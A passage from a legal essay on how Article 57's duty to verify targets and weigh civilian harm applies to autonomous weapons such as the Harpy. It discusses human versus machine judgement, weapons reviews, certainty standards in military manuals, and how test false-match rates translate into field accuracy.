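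Schmitt and Thurnher, who oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, reach nearly the same conclusion. They consider it unlawful to use an autonomous weapon when a human-controlled one is expected to cause less civilian harm without reducing the chance of success or significantly endangering its operator. An attacker who has both a Harpy and a munition with a working recall link would therefore need a military reason to choose the Harpy where civilians might enter the area.

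Jamming could be such a reason, since it may make a link useless near the enemy's air defences. The crew would also have to consider what the linked munition does when it loses contact. If it keeps searching, the link no longer protects civilians. If it breaks off the attack, civilians are better protected, but the enemy can defeat the munition by jamming the signal.

Flight time also matters. An artillery shell cannot be recalled, but little can change in the seconds before it lands. If a munition searches over a road for hours, civilians have far more time to arrive.

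In the example, the crew's responsibility for the harm to the convoy therefore depends on what it could have known and done:

- **The authorities had announced the evacuation.** The convoy was foreseeable at 08:00. The crew should have kept the munition away from the road or ended the search before 09:00.
- **Nobody could have foreseen the convoy, but a drone found it at 09:05 and the link worked.** The launch may have been lawful. If the strike was likely to cause excessive harm, the breach was the failure to suspend the attack.
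- **The munition had no link, but the crew had a suitable one that did.** The main issue is the choice of weapon, and the crew needs to show why the other munition was not a feasible alternative.
- **The crew had no suitable alternative, checked the road at 07:45 and had no way to learn of the convoy or intervene later.** It probably met its duty to verify, provided that it had good reason to expect its information to hold until 10:00.

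Even in the last case, the crew could not rely on the same assessment the next morning, because they would then know that civilian convoys use the road.

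## May a machine carry out part of the duty?

Even the crew that checked the road at 07:45 left one check to the munition. At 10:00 the munition compared a radar emission with its library, found a match and struck, without anyone having looked at that radar first. If the law reserves verification to people, the crew cannot count this comparison towards its duty. Otherwise it can, provided the munition does the comparison well enough and no better check was available.

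### Four tasks

Sari divides the duty to verify into four tasks:

- **Gathering information** about the possible target and its surroundings. The commentary on the 1973 draft of the Protocol mentions reconnaissance on land and from the air, by people or by technical means.
- **Assessing how reliable that information is.** The Danish manual wants several types of intelligence, preferably independent of one another.
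- **Judging legal status**, which is the only task the treaty spells out.
- **Confirming the object**, meaning that the thing the weapon will strike is the thing that passed the other checks.

According to the 1973 commentary, an attacker also may not attack with no information about whether a military objective exists or where it is. This matters for the Harpy because its crew can launch it without knowing where any radar is. The crew can satisfy this requirement if it has good evidence that enemy batteries operate somewhere in the box, but not if it launches merely on the chance of finding one.

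Armed forces already share these tasks among many people. In NATO's procedure for planned strikes, analysts build a file on the target, other staff test the intelligence behind it, and legal advisers help decide whether the target is lawful. Someone else may make the final identification. An autonomous weapon takes over some of this work. To show how much, Sari compares the Harpy with a weapon he imagines, modelled on the SPICE-250 bomb, that searches for two kinds of vehicle at once.

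| Task | Harpy | Weapon that recognises several kinds of vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People collect radar signals and intelligence about the area; the munition detects emissions there | People collect images of the vehicles and intelligence about the area; the weapon detects vehicles there |
| Assessing reliability | People set how certain a match must be; the munition applies that setting to each emission | People set how certain a match must be; the weapon compares each vehicle with features it has learned |
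| Judging legal status | People, before launch, for hostile air-defence radars as a class | People, before launch, for each class of vehicle |
| Confirming the object | The munition, immediately before it dives | The weapon, which also ranks the vehicles and tracks its choice until impact |

The vehicle weapon does much more than the Harpy, although their two columns look alike. It has to tell several classes apart by their appearance, choose among the matches and keep track of the right vehicle while it closes in. The Harpy dives as soon as it has a match. Sari adds that the Harpy needs no separate judgement about what it has found, because the hostile emission itself defines the class. That slightly overstates what the munition does, because people have to supply the fact that the radar is the enemy's.

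### The case for leaving legal judgement to people

The ICRC notes that States and armed groups are abstract entities, so the law of armed conflict works only through human decisions. Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a person always makes the decision to launch one. Machines may carry out "certain technical tasks", but people must determine whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective. They must also judge whether the machine's processes are good enough for that attack.

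Legal status depends on context and values, which no formula fully captures. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If the thief wants to sell them, he or she remains protected. If the aim is to help the enemy, the theft may count as taking a direct part in hostilities, in which case the thief can be attacked while it lasts. A sensor would record the same movements in both cases. The example is persuasive for attacks on people, but it has little bearing on air-defence radars, whose status seldom depends on anyone's motives.

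Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 took a stricter view at an ICRC meeting in 2016. As Sari reports it, he argued that a machine may not identify and attack a military objective unless a person applies legal judgement to an attack "on that specific military objective at that time". Programming the machine to do this instead would be an "abrogation of human agency". Taken literally, this rules out the radar box, because the crew never considers any specific radar.

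The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argue that the law obliges attackers to exercise discretion, that automated systems cannot do so, and that autonomous weapons are therefore unlawful. This is the most consistent version of the case for human judgement, but it depends on whether the law requires a separate exercise of discretion for every target. A commander who decides which radars to attack, where and for how long has also exercised discretion, although earlier and about a group of targets.

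Damian Copeland, another scholar Sari cites, argues from the Protocol's wording that doubt is something people experience. The Protocol requires an attacker who is in "doubt" about certain persons and objects to presume that they are civilian. Sari replies that the rule prescribes what must happen when the information is insufficient, not who must notice. A weapon that does not fire when a match is too uncertain has the same effect as a soldier who holds fire because of doubt.

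That reply works only for uncertainty that shows up in the sensor data. Suppose a munition finds a near-perfect match for a surveillance radar, but the crew has just read a report that the enemy gave several such radars to civilian airports. The report would give the crew good reason to doubt the target, but it would not affect the munition's match. People therefore have to act on doubts that come from outside the sensor data, by changing the library or the area, or by not launching.

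### The case that Article 57 leaves the method open

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the article requires an analysis but doesn't require a human to do it. He sees no legal reason to require a person if a weapon can one day do the analysis as well. He quotes Paul Ney, then general counsel of the US Department of Defense, who said in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of applying the law but should not be "an end in itself".

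Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, likewise want the rules to be neutral between people and machines, so that only performance counts. Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, was more cautious in a 2018 chapter. He accepted that the duty of precaution raises valid concerns about these weapons, but thought their use would probably be lawful in many circumstances. Several of these writers have served governments that make or buy such weapons. Reisner, for instance, formerly headed the Israeli military's international law department. Their arguments still have to be judged against the text.

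Sari also cites three legal scholars in support, including Tim McFarland and William Boothby. McFarland finds no explicit requirement that a person, rather than software, complete any step in targeting. Boothby calls Article 57(2) "agnostic" about who or what takes the precautions, because its wording is passive. His reading fits the duty to cancel an attack, which is not assigned to anyone in particular, better than the duty to verify, which expressly falls on "those who plan or decide".

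Marco Sassòli's argument avoids this difficulty. He accepts that every rule of the law of armed conflict addresses human beings, but argues that planners may be far from the attack in time and place, as long as they define the parameters the weapon applies and make sure it has the information it needs to apply them. On this view, people keep the duty even when a machine carries out part of it. This is the best reading of Article 57. A commander who relies on a satellite image still has the duty, and is answerable if the image was too poor to rely on.

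Jensen uses an example from the targeting scholar Merel Ekelhof to show how much of this reliance already exists. Headquarters approves a target, loads its details into an F-16's systems and sends the pilot to bomb it. In bad weather the pilot cannot see the target and has to trust the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the guided weapon. The pilot does not gather intelligence or carry out a legal analysis at any point. Jensen concludes that responsibility for precautions has long been spread across the chain of command.

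The example supports him on gathering information and judging legal status, which the pilot leaves to others. It supports him less on the disputed task, because headquarters had chosen and checked a particular target before take-off, whereas nobody has done so in the radar box case.

Human judgement can also make identification worse. Schmitt and Thurnher's *Out of the Loop* describes how the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. In 1994, the pilots of two American F-15s made a close visual pass of two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and still mistook them for Iraqi ones. These cases undermine any general assumption that a person's check is more reliable. But they do not show that a machine can judge legal status, since the correct reading from the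 *Vincennes* computers was only of the aircraft's height.

### Does the line between technical and legal work hold?

The ICRC's position depends on separating technical tasks from legal judgement, which Sari doubts is possible. A munition that detects an emission and compares it with a profile is gathering information and assessing its reliability, and Article 57 requires both. In Sari's view, these tasks mix fact and law, so they remain part of the duty even if they are called technical.

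He is right about that, but the legal and factual questions can still be partly separated. In the radar box, people make the legal judgement before launch that every radar of a certain type there is a military objective. The munition then establishes only the fact that a particular emission comes from a radar of that type. If the people were right about the class, a machine can complete the verification of a particular radar without deciding any legal question.

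The same reasoning fails for lorries that an army has borrowed from civilians, because the weapon would have to determine how each one was being used, a kind of judgement the ICRC reserves to people. Technical and legal work can therefore be separated fairly well for objects that are military by nature, but not for those that are military by use. The ICRC wants States to set the limit on these weapons in roughly the same place.

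Sari nevertheless argues that the ICRC must either treat all autonomous weapons as unlawful or accept that a machine may carry out part of the legal determination. If people had to make every determination before activation, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, because nobody can classify an object that the weapon has not yet found. Lieblich and Benvenisti accept that no autonomous weapon can be lawful. The ICRC does not, since it proposes to ban only autonomous weapons that attack people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The draft rules before governments are also based on the assumption that some autonomous weapons are lawful.

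The ICRC can avoid the dilemma by treating the judgement about the class as the human determination and the match as a technical task. Its position could then allow a narrow group of weapons, such as a munition that searches briefly for a distinctive military radar where the crew has good grounds to rule out every other source of a match. But the ICRC would have to accept that the match is part of verifying the target, and that a person's determination can cover radars nobody has yet found.

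Sari's own conclusion goes too far in the other direction. He argues that an attacker may delegate all four tasks "in their entirety" to a capable system where the disadvantages of human involvement would far outweigh any protection it could add. But in both of his cases, people judged the legal status of the target class before launch. He gives no example of a weapon that could determine without human input which kinds of object are military objectives, and the examples of the lorries and the airport radar suggest how hard that would be.

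### When a person could check better

Even if a machine may do part of the work, the attacker must still do "everything feasible". Sari accepts that, other things being equal, the duty requires people to be involved where they could feasibly carry out a task themselves with greater confidence than the machine. Boothby agrees that an attacker who can meet the duty with a crewed aircraft but not with an autonomous weapon should send the crewed aircraft.

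The comparison covers more than the final decision to strike. According to *Out of the Loop*, an attacker must make full use of any sensor, on the weapon or elsewhere, that would make identification more reliable. The attacker may not send an autonomous weapon alone if an outside source would measurably improve identification and is militarily feasible to use. For instance, the attacker should send a drone first if it could narrow down where the enemy is. Sending the drone would not be feasible if the risk to it were out of proportion to what it could add, or if it were needed elsewhere against more valuable targets or to prevent greater civilian harm.

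Suppose a commander wants to destroy air-defence radars in an area that also contains a few villages. The force has a fully autonomous munition like the Harpy and an operator-guided one like the Mini Harpy. Both can reach the area and carry the same signal library.

If the data link works, the commander should normally choose the guided munition, whose camera lets the operator see whether the source of a signal looks like a missile battery or a weather station. A camera already pointing at a radar can still show it after the signal stops, so a delay of half a minute may make very little difference, even if the enemy's radars transmit for only 20 seconds. If operators would catch most of the false matches and lose only an occasional genuine radar, it would be hard to argue that their check is not feasible.

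The autonomous munition could still be the better choice in some conditions. Thick cloud might block the camera's view. The box might lie over open sea, where only warships carry that type of radar and an operator would add almost nothing to the identification. Guided munitions might also be scarce. If the commander has two of them and six autonomous ones, and must attack targets both near the villages and in empty desert, the commander should use the guided ones near the villages and the autonomous ones in the desert.

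The operator's check must also be genuine. Anderson and colleagues observe that whether a supervised weapon is autonomous in practice depends on how it is staffed, how its operators are trained and how well they oversee it. If one operator must approve strikes by 20 munitions at once, with two seconds for each, guided munitions may be little better than autonomous ones. The commander could fix this by launching fewer at a time.

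Suppose the enemy jams every link inside the box. The operator can no longer check anything, so the guided munition loses its advantage. The commander should first look for another way for a human to check the targets, such as a relay aircraft, a drone that records images and brings them back, or a strike on the jammer. Waiting may also be feasible if the radars threaten nobody that day. If none of these options is practicable, comparison with the guided munition no longer rules out the autonomous one.

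Jamming can cut off the human check, but it does not make the machine's check any better. If a civilian radar in the area might match the munition's target library, the autonomous munition was unsuitable before the jamming and still is. An attacker who cannot verify a target well enough by any available means must not attack it.

The hardest case is a link that works at launch but fails during the search. *Out of the Loop* quotes the US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy, which requires semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications fail, they do not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. A guided munition built to that standard would break off the search. A commander who has reason to expect jamming and sets the munition to continue searching alone is planning an autonomous attack and must be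 able to justify it as one.

The comparison can also favour the machine. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that an autonomous weapon might have more precise sensors than any crewed system available, or perform better in a dangerous and fast-changing setting. If it identified radars more reliably than a frightened pilot with three seconds to decide, the duty would give the commander a reason to use it. The rule requires the better feasible check, which will often but not always include a person.

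### Do engineers "plan or decide"?

Engineers and technicians help determine what a munition will strike before the commander chooses it. They decide which signals go into the library and how the software handles an imperfect match. Schmitt and Thurnher describe programming as the first point at which human judgement enters the attack, because a person turns a qualitative decision into numbers that the software can apply. In weapons whose settings users cannot adjust, this programming happens during development, perhaps years before any attack.

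Jensen concludes that "those who plan or decide upon an attack" includes people involved in researching, producing, reviewing and approving a weapon. He believes this wide reading leaves no gap in accountability. But the drafting history he relies on does not support so wide a reading, because the delegations he quotes were arguing about military ranks, not the people who design weapons.

The words "an attack" also support a narrower reading. An engineer who compiles a general library in peacetime does not know who will use it, where or against whom, and so is not planning an attack in any ordinary sense. A technician at an air base who selects the entries for that night's mission knows the enemy and the area, and the selection determines what the munition may strike. If the technician has real discretion, they would probably count as one of the planners under the British manual's test. If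 they only load a list that someone else has approved, the person who approved it is the planner.

People who neither plan nor decide on an attack may still have to act on what they know. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations that Jensen quotes, states that although the duty is limited to planners and deciders, others must take appropriate steps if they learn that an intended target is protected. The manual is about cyberattacks, but the principle applies equally to a signal library. An engineer who discovers that one entry also matches a civilian weather radar should warn the forces that use the library.

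A commander cannot excuse a bad strike by saying that the engineers had verified the target. Anderson and colleagues expect that, for the foreseeable future, commanders will still take most precautions when they plan an operation. The ICRC requires users to understand the sensors and the target profile, and how weather, jamming or deception might affect them. It considers activating an autonomous weapon indiscriminate if the user does not know what else might trigger a strike. A commander needs to know which radars are in the library, which civilian radars resemble them and what the munition does with a partial match, but does not need to read the code. Engineers have to supply those facts in a form that a commander can use.

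### What a weapons review can settle

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a State that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would be prohibited in some or all circumstances. Schmitt and Thurnher believe that customary law also requires a legal review before a State uses a new weapon. Anderson and colleagues note that neither the United States nor Israel appears to have taken an official position on whether it does, although both have long had formal review procedures. American policy requires a review of an autonomous weapon before formal development and another before it enters service.

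A review can establish whether the weapon can be used lawfully in the conditions it was designed for. For a Harpy-like munition, the reviewers could ask whether the seeker distinguishes the listed radars from civilian ones, whether the munition stays inside its assigned area and whether the abort works. They could then approve it on conditions, for example that crews use it only over the sea or only against missile-guidance radars. Anderson and colleagues want lawyers to join the designers early, so that legal requirements become testable engineering requirements.

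A weapons review under Article 36 covers the weapon's intended use, not each attack. The committee that reported on Article 36 to the Diplomatic Conference explained that States need not foresee every possible misuse. Schmitt and Thurnher exclude proportionality from the review because it depends on the civilians and the military advantage in a particular situation. They add that even a weapon that cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants may pass if it is meant for places without civilians and its users can confine it there. Approval on that basis gives no assurance that the weapon can be used lawfully in an area that contains villages.

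Jensen relies heavily on reviews to ensure that autonomous weapons can apply the precautions in Article 57. A review can rule out a weapon that could never apply them, but it cannot show a commander whether a civilian radar is transmitting in the target area on the morning of an attack. The crew has to verify that. The ICRC also does not regard reviews as a substitute for agreed international limits, partly because States disagree about what the existing law requires.

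The ICRC says that a State must review a weapon again when a modification alters how the weapon functions or what effects it has, including changes that result from machine learning. Crews may update a signal library at short notice when the enemy introduces a new radar. Correcting an old frequency hardly calls for a new review, but adding a type of radar that civilian airports also use would change what the munition attacks. A State's reviewers could decide in advance which changes a base may make on its own and which need their review.

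## How certain must the match be, and what can tests show?

The tolerance technicians set when they add a radar to the library determines how much doubt the attacker accepts about each strike. The Protocol gives no figure for how much doubt is acceptable. Several military manuals describe a level of certainty, but only in words.

### What the manuals require

The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol sets the strictest standard. It would require planners to call for more information even if there is "only slight doubt" about a target. Sari notes that critics have widely rejected this as unrealistic, because intelligence in war is rarely complete. The criticism is fair if the commentary means that an attacker must hold fire until no doubt remains. If it means only that an attacker with doubts must look again where possible, it adds little to the duty to do everything feasible.

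The United Kingdom accepts more doubt. On ratifying the Protocol, it declared that the presumption of civilian status applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the information reasonably available. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Joint Services Publication 383* (2011), which amends the British military manual, quotes this declaration, including its proviso that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops or preserve the military situation. But the declaration concerns people. For objects normally used for civilian purposes, the amended manual keeps the treaty's unqualified "doubt", so "substantial doubt" applies to a lorry or a radar only by analogy.

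Norway comes closest to giving a number. Its manual allows an attack only if the person or object is more likely than not a lawful target, meaning a probability above 50 per cent. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". French forces must reach it when they analyse the target and again before any engagement. The Spanish manual describes moving from doubt, which calls for more information, to reasonable certainty based on the information available at the time. Neither country gives a percentage, but both presumably mean well above 50. Sari regards such standards of positive identification as policies for applying the law and as weak evidence of a legal threshold.

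The United States does not set a level of certainty. Its Law of War Manual requires a good-faith belief that the target is a military objective and rules out attacks based on "mere speculation". For example, it is not enough that a person is male and of military age.

Until July 2023, the manual also denied that customary law presumes people or objects to be civilian. Under the revised text, commanders are to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Michael Schmitt, who co-wrote *Out of the Loop*, had argued for such a change since 2016 and welcomes it in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). Another Articles of War essay on the *2023 DoD Manual Revision* quotes the earlier manual, which refused a presumption because it might encourage defenders to stop separating their forces from civilians.

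The revised manual still allows an attack despite "some doubt", provided that commanders act in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target and try to reduce the risk to civilians. For the radar box, this means the crew must start by treating an emitter it knows nothing about as protected, but the revision does not settle how much evidence the crew needs before attacking. Because a munition has no beliefs, the good-faith standard has to apply to the commander who launches it, and to what that commander knows about how often the munition is wrong.

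Schmitt and Sari both think that the required level of certainty depends on the value of the target and the harm that a misidentification would cause, and that looking for one fixed threshold is a mistake. They would let an attacker accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. In his Articles of War essay, Schmitt would discount that value for uncertainty about whether the identification is right, whether the weapon will destroy the target, and whether destroying it will have the intended effect. The revised US manual lists similar considerations, including the time and resources available and the risks to friendly forces.

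This is probably a fair description of how careful commanders decide. But attackers estimate the value of their own targets, so a commander who badly wants to destroy something can use its value to excuse poor identification.

The approach is also harder to apply to a class-and-area attack. A pilot can decide how certain to be about each object in view, but the crew has to decide in advance for everything the munition may detect. If the software allows, the crew could require a closer match for surveillance radars, which airports also use, than for missile-guidance radars, and a closer match near a village than in open desert. If the munition accepts only one setting, it has to be strict enough for the part of the area where a mistaken strike would do the most harm.

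### From a test score to the chance that a match is correct

Suppose a manufacturer reports that its weapon detects 95 per cent of real targets and wrongly matches 1 per cent of other objects. The chance that a given match is correct also depends on how many real targets and how many other objects the weapon meets, so a commander cannot conclude from these figures alone that a match is 95 or 99 per cent certain.

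Let s be the detection rate, f the false-match rate, and p the share of real targets among all the objects that the weapon compares with its target profile. If it meets N objects, N·p of them are real targets and it matches s·N·p of those. The other N·(1−p) objects produce f·N·(1−p) false matches. Dividing the correct matches by all the matches removes N:

correct share of matches = s·p / (s·p + f·(1−p))

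The table applies this to four illustrative cases, all with s = 95% and f = 1%.

| What the weapon meets | Real targets | Other objects | Correct matches expected | False matches expected | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket launchers among the traffic of a district | 20 | 1,980 | 19 | 19.8 | 49% |
| Hostile radars among all emitters in a box | 10 | 50 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 95% |
| The same box after nine hostile radars have left | 1 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 66% |
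| Launchers in a column that a drone has just watched | 20 | 20 | 19 | 0.2 | 99% |

If the weapon encounters these objects in random order and strikes the first one that matches, the share of matches that are correct is roughly the probability that it hits a real target.

In the first case, a match has a 51 per cent chance of being wrong. That narrowly fails Norway's test and falls far short of reasonable certainty. It would surely also count as substantial doubt, by analogy with the British declaration. The American standard sets no numerical threshold, but a commander who has seen this calculation could hardly believe in good faith that whatever the weapon strikes will be a launcher.

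The second case, with ten hostile radars among 60 emitters, easily passes Norway's test and probably those of France, Spain and the United Kingdom. An American commander could rely on such a match after taking the other feasible precautions. A strict reader of the ICRC commentary would still call for more information, since one match in 20 is wrong, which means about one wrong strike for every 20 munitions launched.

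The weapons in these two cases have the same test scores. The launcher weapon's makers would have to cut its false-match rate from 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent to bring it up to 95 per cent by better recognition alone. The crew can achieve more by confining the search to the column in the last row, so the choice of area can matter more than a large improvement in the software.

The calculation is only as accurate as the crew's estimate of what is in the area. If nine of the ten radars have left, the share of matches that are correct falls to 66 per cent, although the munition has not changed. If all ten have left, every match is false. The Patriot batteries of 2003 were in that position because no Iraqi aircraft were flying.

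A low average false-match rate can also hide consistent errors on one type of emitter. Suppose five of the 50 other emitters are weather radars whose pulses fall within the library's tolerance. The munition will match all five every time, and even if it matches none of the other 45, only 66 per cent of its matches will be correct. A test across hundreds of emitter types might still give a false-match rate of 1 per cent. Before relying on that figure, the crew needs to know whether the test included the kind of weather radar that operates in its box.

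*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) treats measuring the false positive rate as a precaution in itself. Without that rate, nobody can judge whether a further precaution is worth the military disadvantage it causes. Halving the errors brings a much larger benefit if two in ten proposed targets are wrong than if only one in 100 is.

Wolf defines the "rate of false positives" as the rate at which a system classifies non-targets as targets, but in some examples uses the term for the share of proposed targets that are wrong. For the launchers in the district, the first figure is 1 per cent and the second is 51 per cent. A commander who hears that a weapon has "1 per cent false positives" should ask which figure that is.

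### What recognition tests have found

The formula also assumes that s and f are the same in the field as in the test. Recent experiments give reason to doubt this, at least for weapons that recognise vehicles from images.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a neural network to tell 40 types of civilian vehicle apart in radar images. The training images came from two plain settings, sandstone and bare soil. The network correctly classified 96.8 per cent of other images from those settings, but only 22.8 per cent of nearly 78,000 images from factory, urban and woodland settings. Guessing would give 2.5 per cent. A second network, which had first been trained on about 180,000 radar images, correctly classified only 16.8 per cent of the images from the new settings.

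The network failed partly because it had learned the ground as well as the vehicles. When Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every image and retrained the network, it still scored 75.6 per cent in the familiar settings but only 6.9 per cent in the new ones. With the background removed instead, its score in the new settings rose to 30.8 per cent, so the background explains some of the failure but far from all of it.

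An older set of images showing ten types of military vehicle has the same flaw. The network scored 99.1 per cent on the full images, and 73.3 per cent when given only a narrow frame of ground around the edge. A near-perfect score on such a test may partly reflect where the vehicles were parked.

Accuracy also depended on the viewing angle. Shaya kept the number of training images constant and changed the radar's downward viewing angle. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. A missile that approaches more steeply than its designers expected could lose accuracy in the same way.

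Another experiment tested the effect of gaps in the library. The network had seen 30 types of vehicle at the test angle, and the other ten only from an angle 45 degrees away. It identified 9 per cent of the images of those ten types correctly and mistook 89.5 per cent for one of the 30 familiar types. Its accuracy on the familiar types was 68.6 per cent, so a user who tested only those would not have noticed the problem. A weapon could make the same mistake with a local make of lorry missing from its training images.

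These percentages cannot be used directly in the formula. Shaya's network had to choose among 40 types, and confusing two kinds of van lowered its score. A weapon that only has to separate rocket launchers from everything else has an easier task, and its makers may have far better data. The experiments do show that a score from one place is a poor guide to performance in another. A commander should therefore ask where the testers collected their images as well as what the score was.

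Liezenga, Nijskens and a group of European research institutes and arms companies tested eight families of detection software on new footage, from ordinary cameras, of people and vehicles at military sites (*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, 2026). The software had been trained on civilian images. The footage comprised 3,316 frames from 80 videos and included snow in Norway, some rain in France, and objects partly hidden by trees.

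The measure was average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many objects the software finds with how many of its detections are right. The best program scored 29.3. The best score on the aerial images was 18.7, which rose to 27.1 after the team retrained the software on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities. For small objects seen from the air, no program reached 10 on a stricter version of the measure.

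The test was easier than a weapon's task because it counted tanks, lorries and cars as "vehicles", so the software did not have to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. But the scoring was too strict when the software found a tank and left the barrel out of its outline, which lowered the score although it would hardly matter to a crew. The test also cannot isolate the effect of weather, since all the Norwegian footage was shot from the ground and all the French footage from the air. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. A serious manufacturer would do that, so a fielded weapon should perform better than these programs did.

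Neither study included decoys or battle damage. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of research on radar images, lists deformed shapes, partly hidden objects and jamming among the conditions a recognition system must withstand. Armed forces that have measured these effects have little reason to publish the results, because an enemy could use them to build better decoys.

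The formula can show how much decoys might matter. Suppose the enemy places 40 dummy launchers in the district from the first row of the table, and each has an 80 per cent chance of fooling the weapon. The dummies add 32 false matches, and the share of matches that are correct falls from 49 to 27 per cent. A stricter match setting may not help much, since the dummies' builders were trying to copy the features the weapon detects. Under the Harvard manual on air and missile warfare, which Sari cites, attackers are expected to take possible enemy disinformation into account when they verify a target. A crew that knows the enemy uses dummies must therefore include them in its estimate.

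A convincing test also has to be large. If testers show a weapon n civilian vehicles and it matches none of them, they can be 95 per cent confident that its false-match rate is below about 3/n. To confirm the 0.05 per cent rate that the launcher weapon needs, they would have to show it about 6,000 vehicles with no false matches. Six thousand pictures of the same ten lorries would prove much less because, as Shaya points out, images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are nearly duplicates.

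### What a confidence threshold does

Recognition software usually gives each match a score, and people set the minimum score at which the weapon may attack. Raising that minimum, like tightening the tolerance in a radar library, reduces false matches but increases missed targets.

Wolf illustrates the trade-off with a system that looks for a set of features. Something that shows every feature has a 99 per cent chance of being a target, but only half of real targets show them all. If the user accepts anything that shows 90 per cent of the features, the system finds more targets but also wrongly selects more civilians.

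In the launcher case, suppose a higher threshold cuts the detection rate from 95 to 50 per cent and the false-match rate from 1 to 0.05 per cent. The weapon would then make ten correct matches and about one false one, so 91 per cent of its matches would be correct, but it would miss half the launchers. Wolf treats such choices as a question of what is feasible, in which commanders weigh the civilians spared against the military advantage lost. But the attack must still meet the minimum standards of distinction, so a commander may not lower the threshold below the level those standards require merely because too few targets pass it.

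A threshold of 90 per cent works only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that about 90 of every 100 matches with a score of 90 per cent are correct. Scores can be accurate in a test and badly wrong in the field because the mix of objects is different. If half the vehicles in a test are launchers, the formula with s = 95% and f = 1% gives 99 per cent correct matches. Software calibrated on that test may also report 99 per cent for the same kind of match in the district, where only 49 per cent are correct. Engineers can correct for this if they know roughly what share of the vehicles in the area are launchers, but that estimate again depends on the crew's intelligence.

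Unfamiliar objects cause a different problem. Many recognition programs divide a total score of 100 per cent among the types they know, with nothing set aside for "none of these". A strange vehicle that looks slightly more like a launcher than like anything else in the library can therefore receive a high score, so raising the threshold will not reliably stop the attack. In Shaya's experiment, the network often mislabelled the missing vehicle types. Shaya describes these errors as confident misidentifications, but the experiment did not report the scores, so it does not show how certain the network appeared.

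Shaya proposes a check that does not depend on the score. The radar's viewing angle is always known, so the software can compare it with the angles in the library for each candidate type and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is too large. A munition without a data link would have to break off the attack instead. Designers could add similar limits for terrain, so a weapon tested only over desert would not attack in a town.

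### How often people get it wrong

People misidentify targets too. American forces mistakenly attacked British vehicles in 1991 and two US Army helicopters in 1994. Wolf mentions NATO's 1999 strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the attackers had mistaken for a different building. A sound judgement about the intended building could not have protected the people in the embassy.

An error rate cannot be calculated from these incidents, because nobody has published how many similar identifications were correct. Casualty records do not fill that gap. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) reports that the US military has not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025. Even a complete count would combine people killed through misidentification with people killed beside a correctly identified target.

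The formula also applies to human observers. If a pilot judging by appearance alone recognised 95 per cent of launchers in the district and mistook 1 per cent of other vehicles for them, only 49 per cent of the pilot's launcher identifications would be correct, as before. If the pilot mistook 5 per cent of the other vehicles for launchers, there would be 99 false identifications for every 19 correct ones, so only 16 per cent would be correct.

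People often have more information, though. A pilot may have seen the vehicle leave a military depot, or may notice that it is queuing at a petrol station. Such facts change the probability for that particular vehicle. But expectations can also mislead people, as they misled the pilots in 1991. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason for software to produce more false positives than people do. To find out which does better, testers would have to try both on the same vehicles, in the same weather, with the same time to decide.

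A person and a machine can also check each other. Suppose an operator reviews the weapon's matches in the district and rejects 80 per cent of the false ones and 10 per cent of the correct ones. About 17 correct matches and four false ones remain, so the correct share rises from 49 to 81 per cent. That satisfies Norway's test, though perhaps not France's or Spain's.

This gain depends on the operator noticing errors that the software missed. An operator who sees only the blurred image that misled the software may well accept the same lorries. Wolf therefore distinguishes asking whether a proposed target looks right from checking it against features that the software did not use.

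The extra feature also has to be relevant. In 2024, *+972 Magazine* reported that when a program called Lavender proposed people as targets, the Israeli operators who reviewed them checked only that each one was male. The report's accuracy is disputed, but such a check could not have caught any man wrongly proposed as a target. In the launcher case, an operator might watch the vehicle for a minute to see whether it raises a launch rail or stops to let passengers off.

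## How can civilian harm be weighed before the target is known?

A weapon that never mistakes a lorry for a rocket launcher could still kill the passengers of a lorry parked beside one. Article 57 therefore requires attackers to weigh the expected harm to civilians as well as verify the target. A pilot attacking a known radar can study its surroundings, but a crew that has specified only radars within an area has to judge the strike without knowing which radar the munition will hit, when, or who will be nearby.

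### What the crew does not know at launch

Zając (2023), a philosopher who uses the legal wording to discuss the ethics of these weapons, divides proportionality into three judgements, all of which depend on the target: how much the attack would harm civilians, how much military advantage it would bring, and whether the harm would be excessive compared with the advantage.

The harm depends on who and what is near the radar. The ICRC also counts indirect harm that the attacker could reasonably foresee, however late or far away it occurs. In Zając's example, an attack on a bridge also damages a power plant, and people die days later because their phones have run out of charge and they cannot call an ambulance. A strike on a radar next to a town's electricity substation could have similar effects even if nobody lived within a kilometre.

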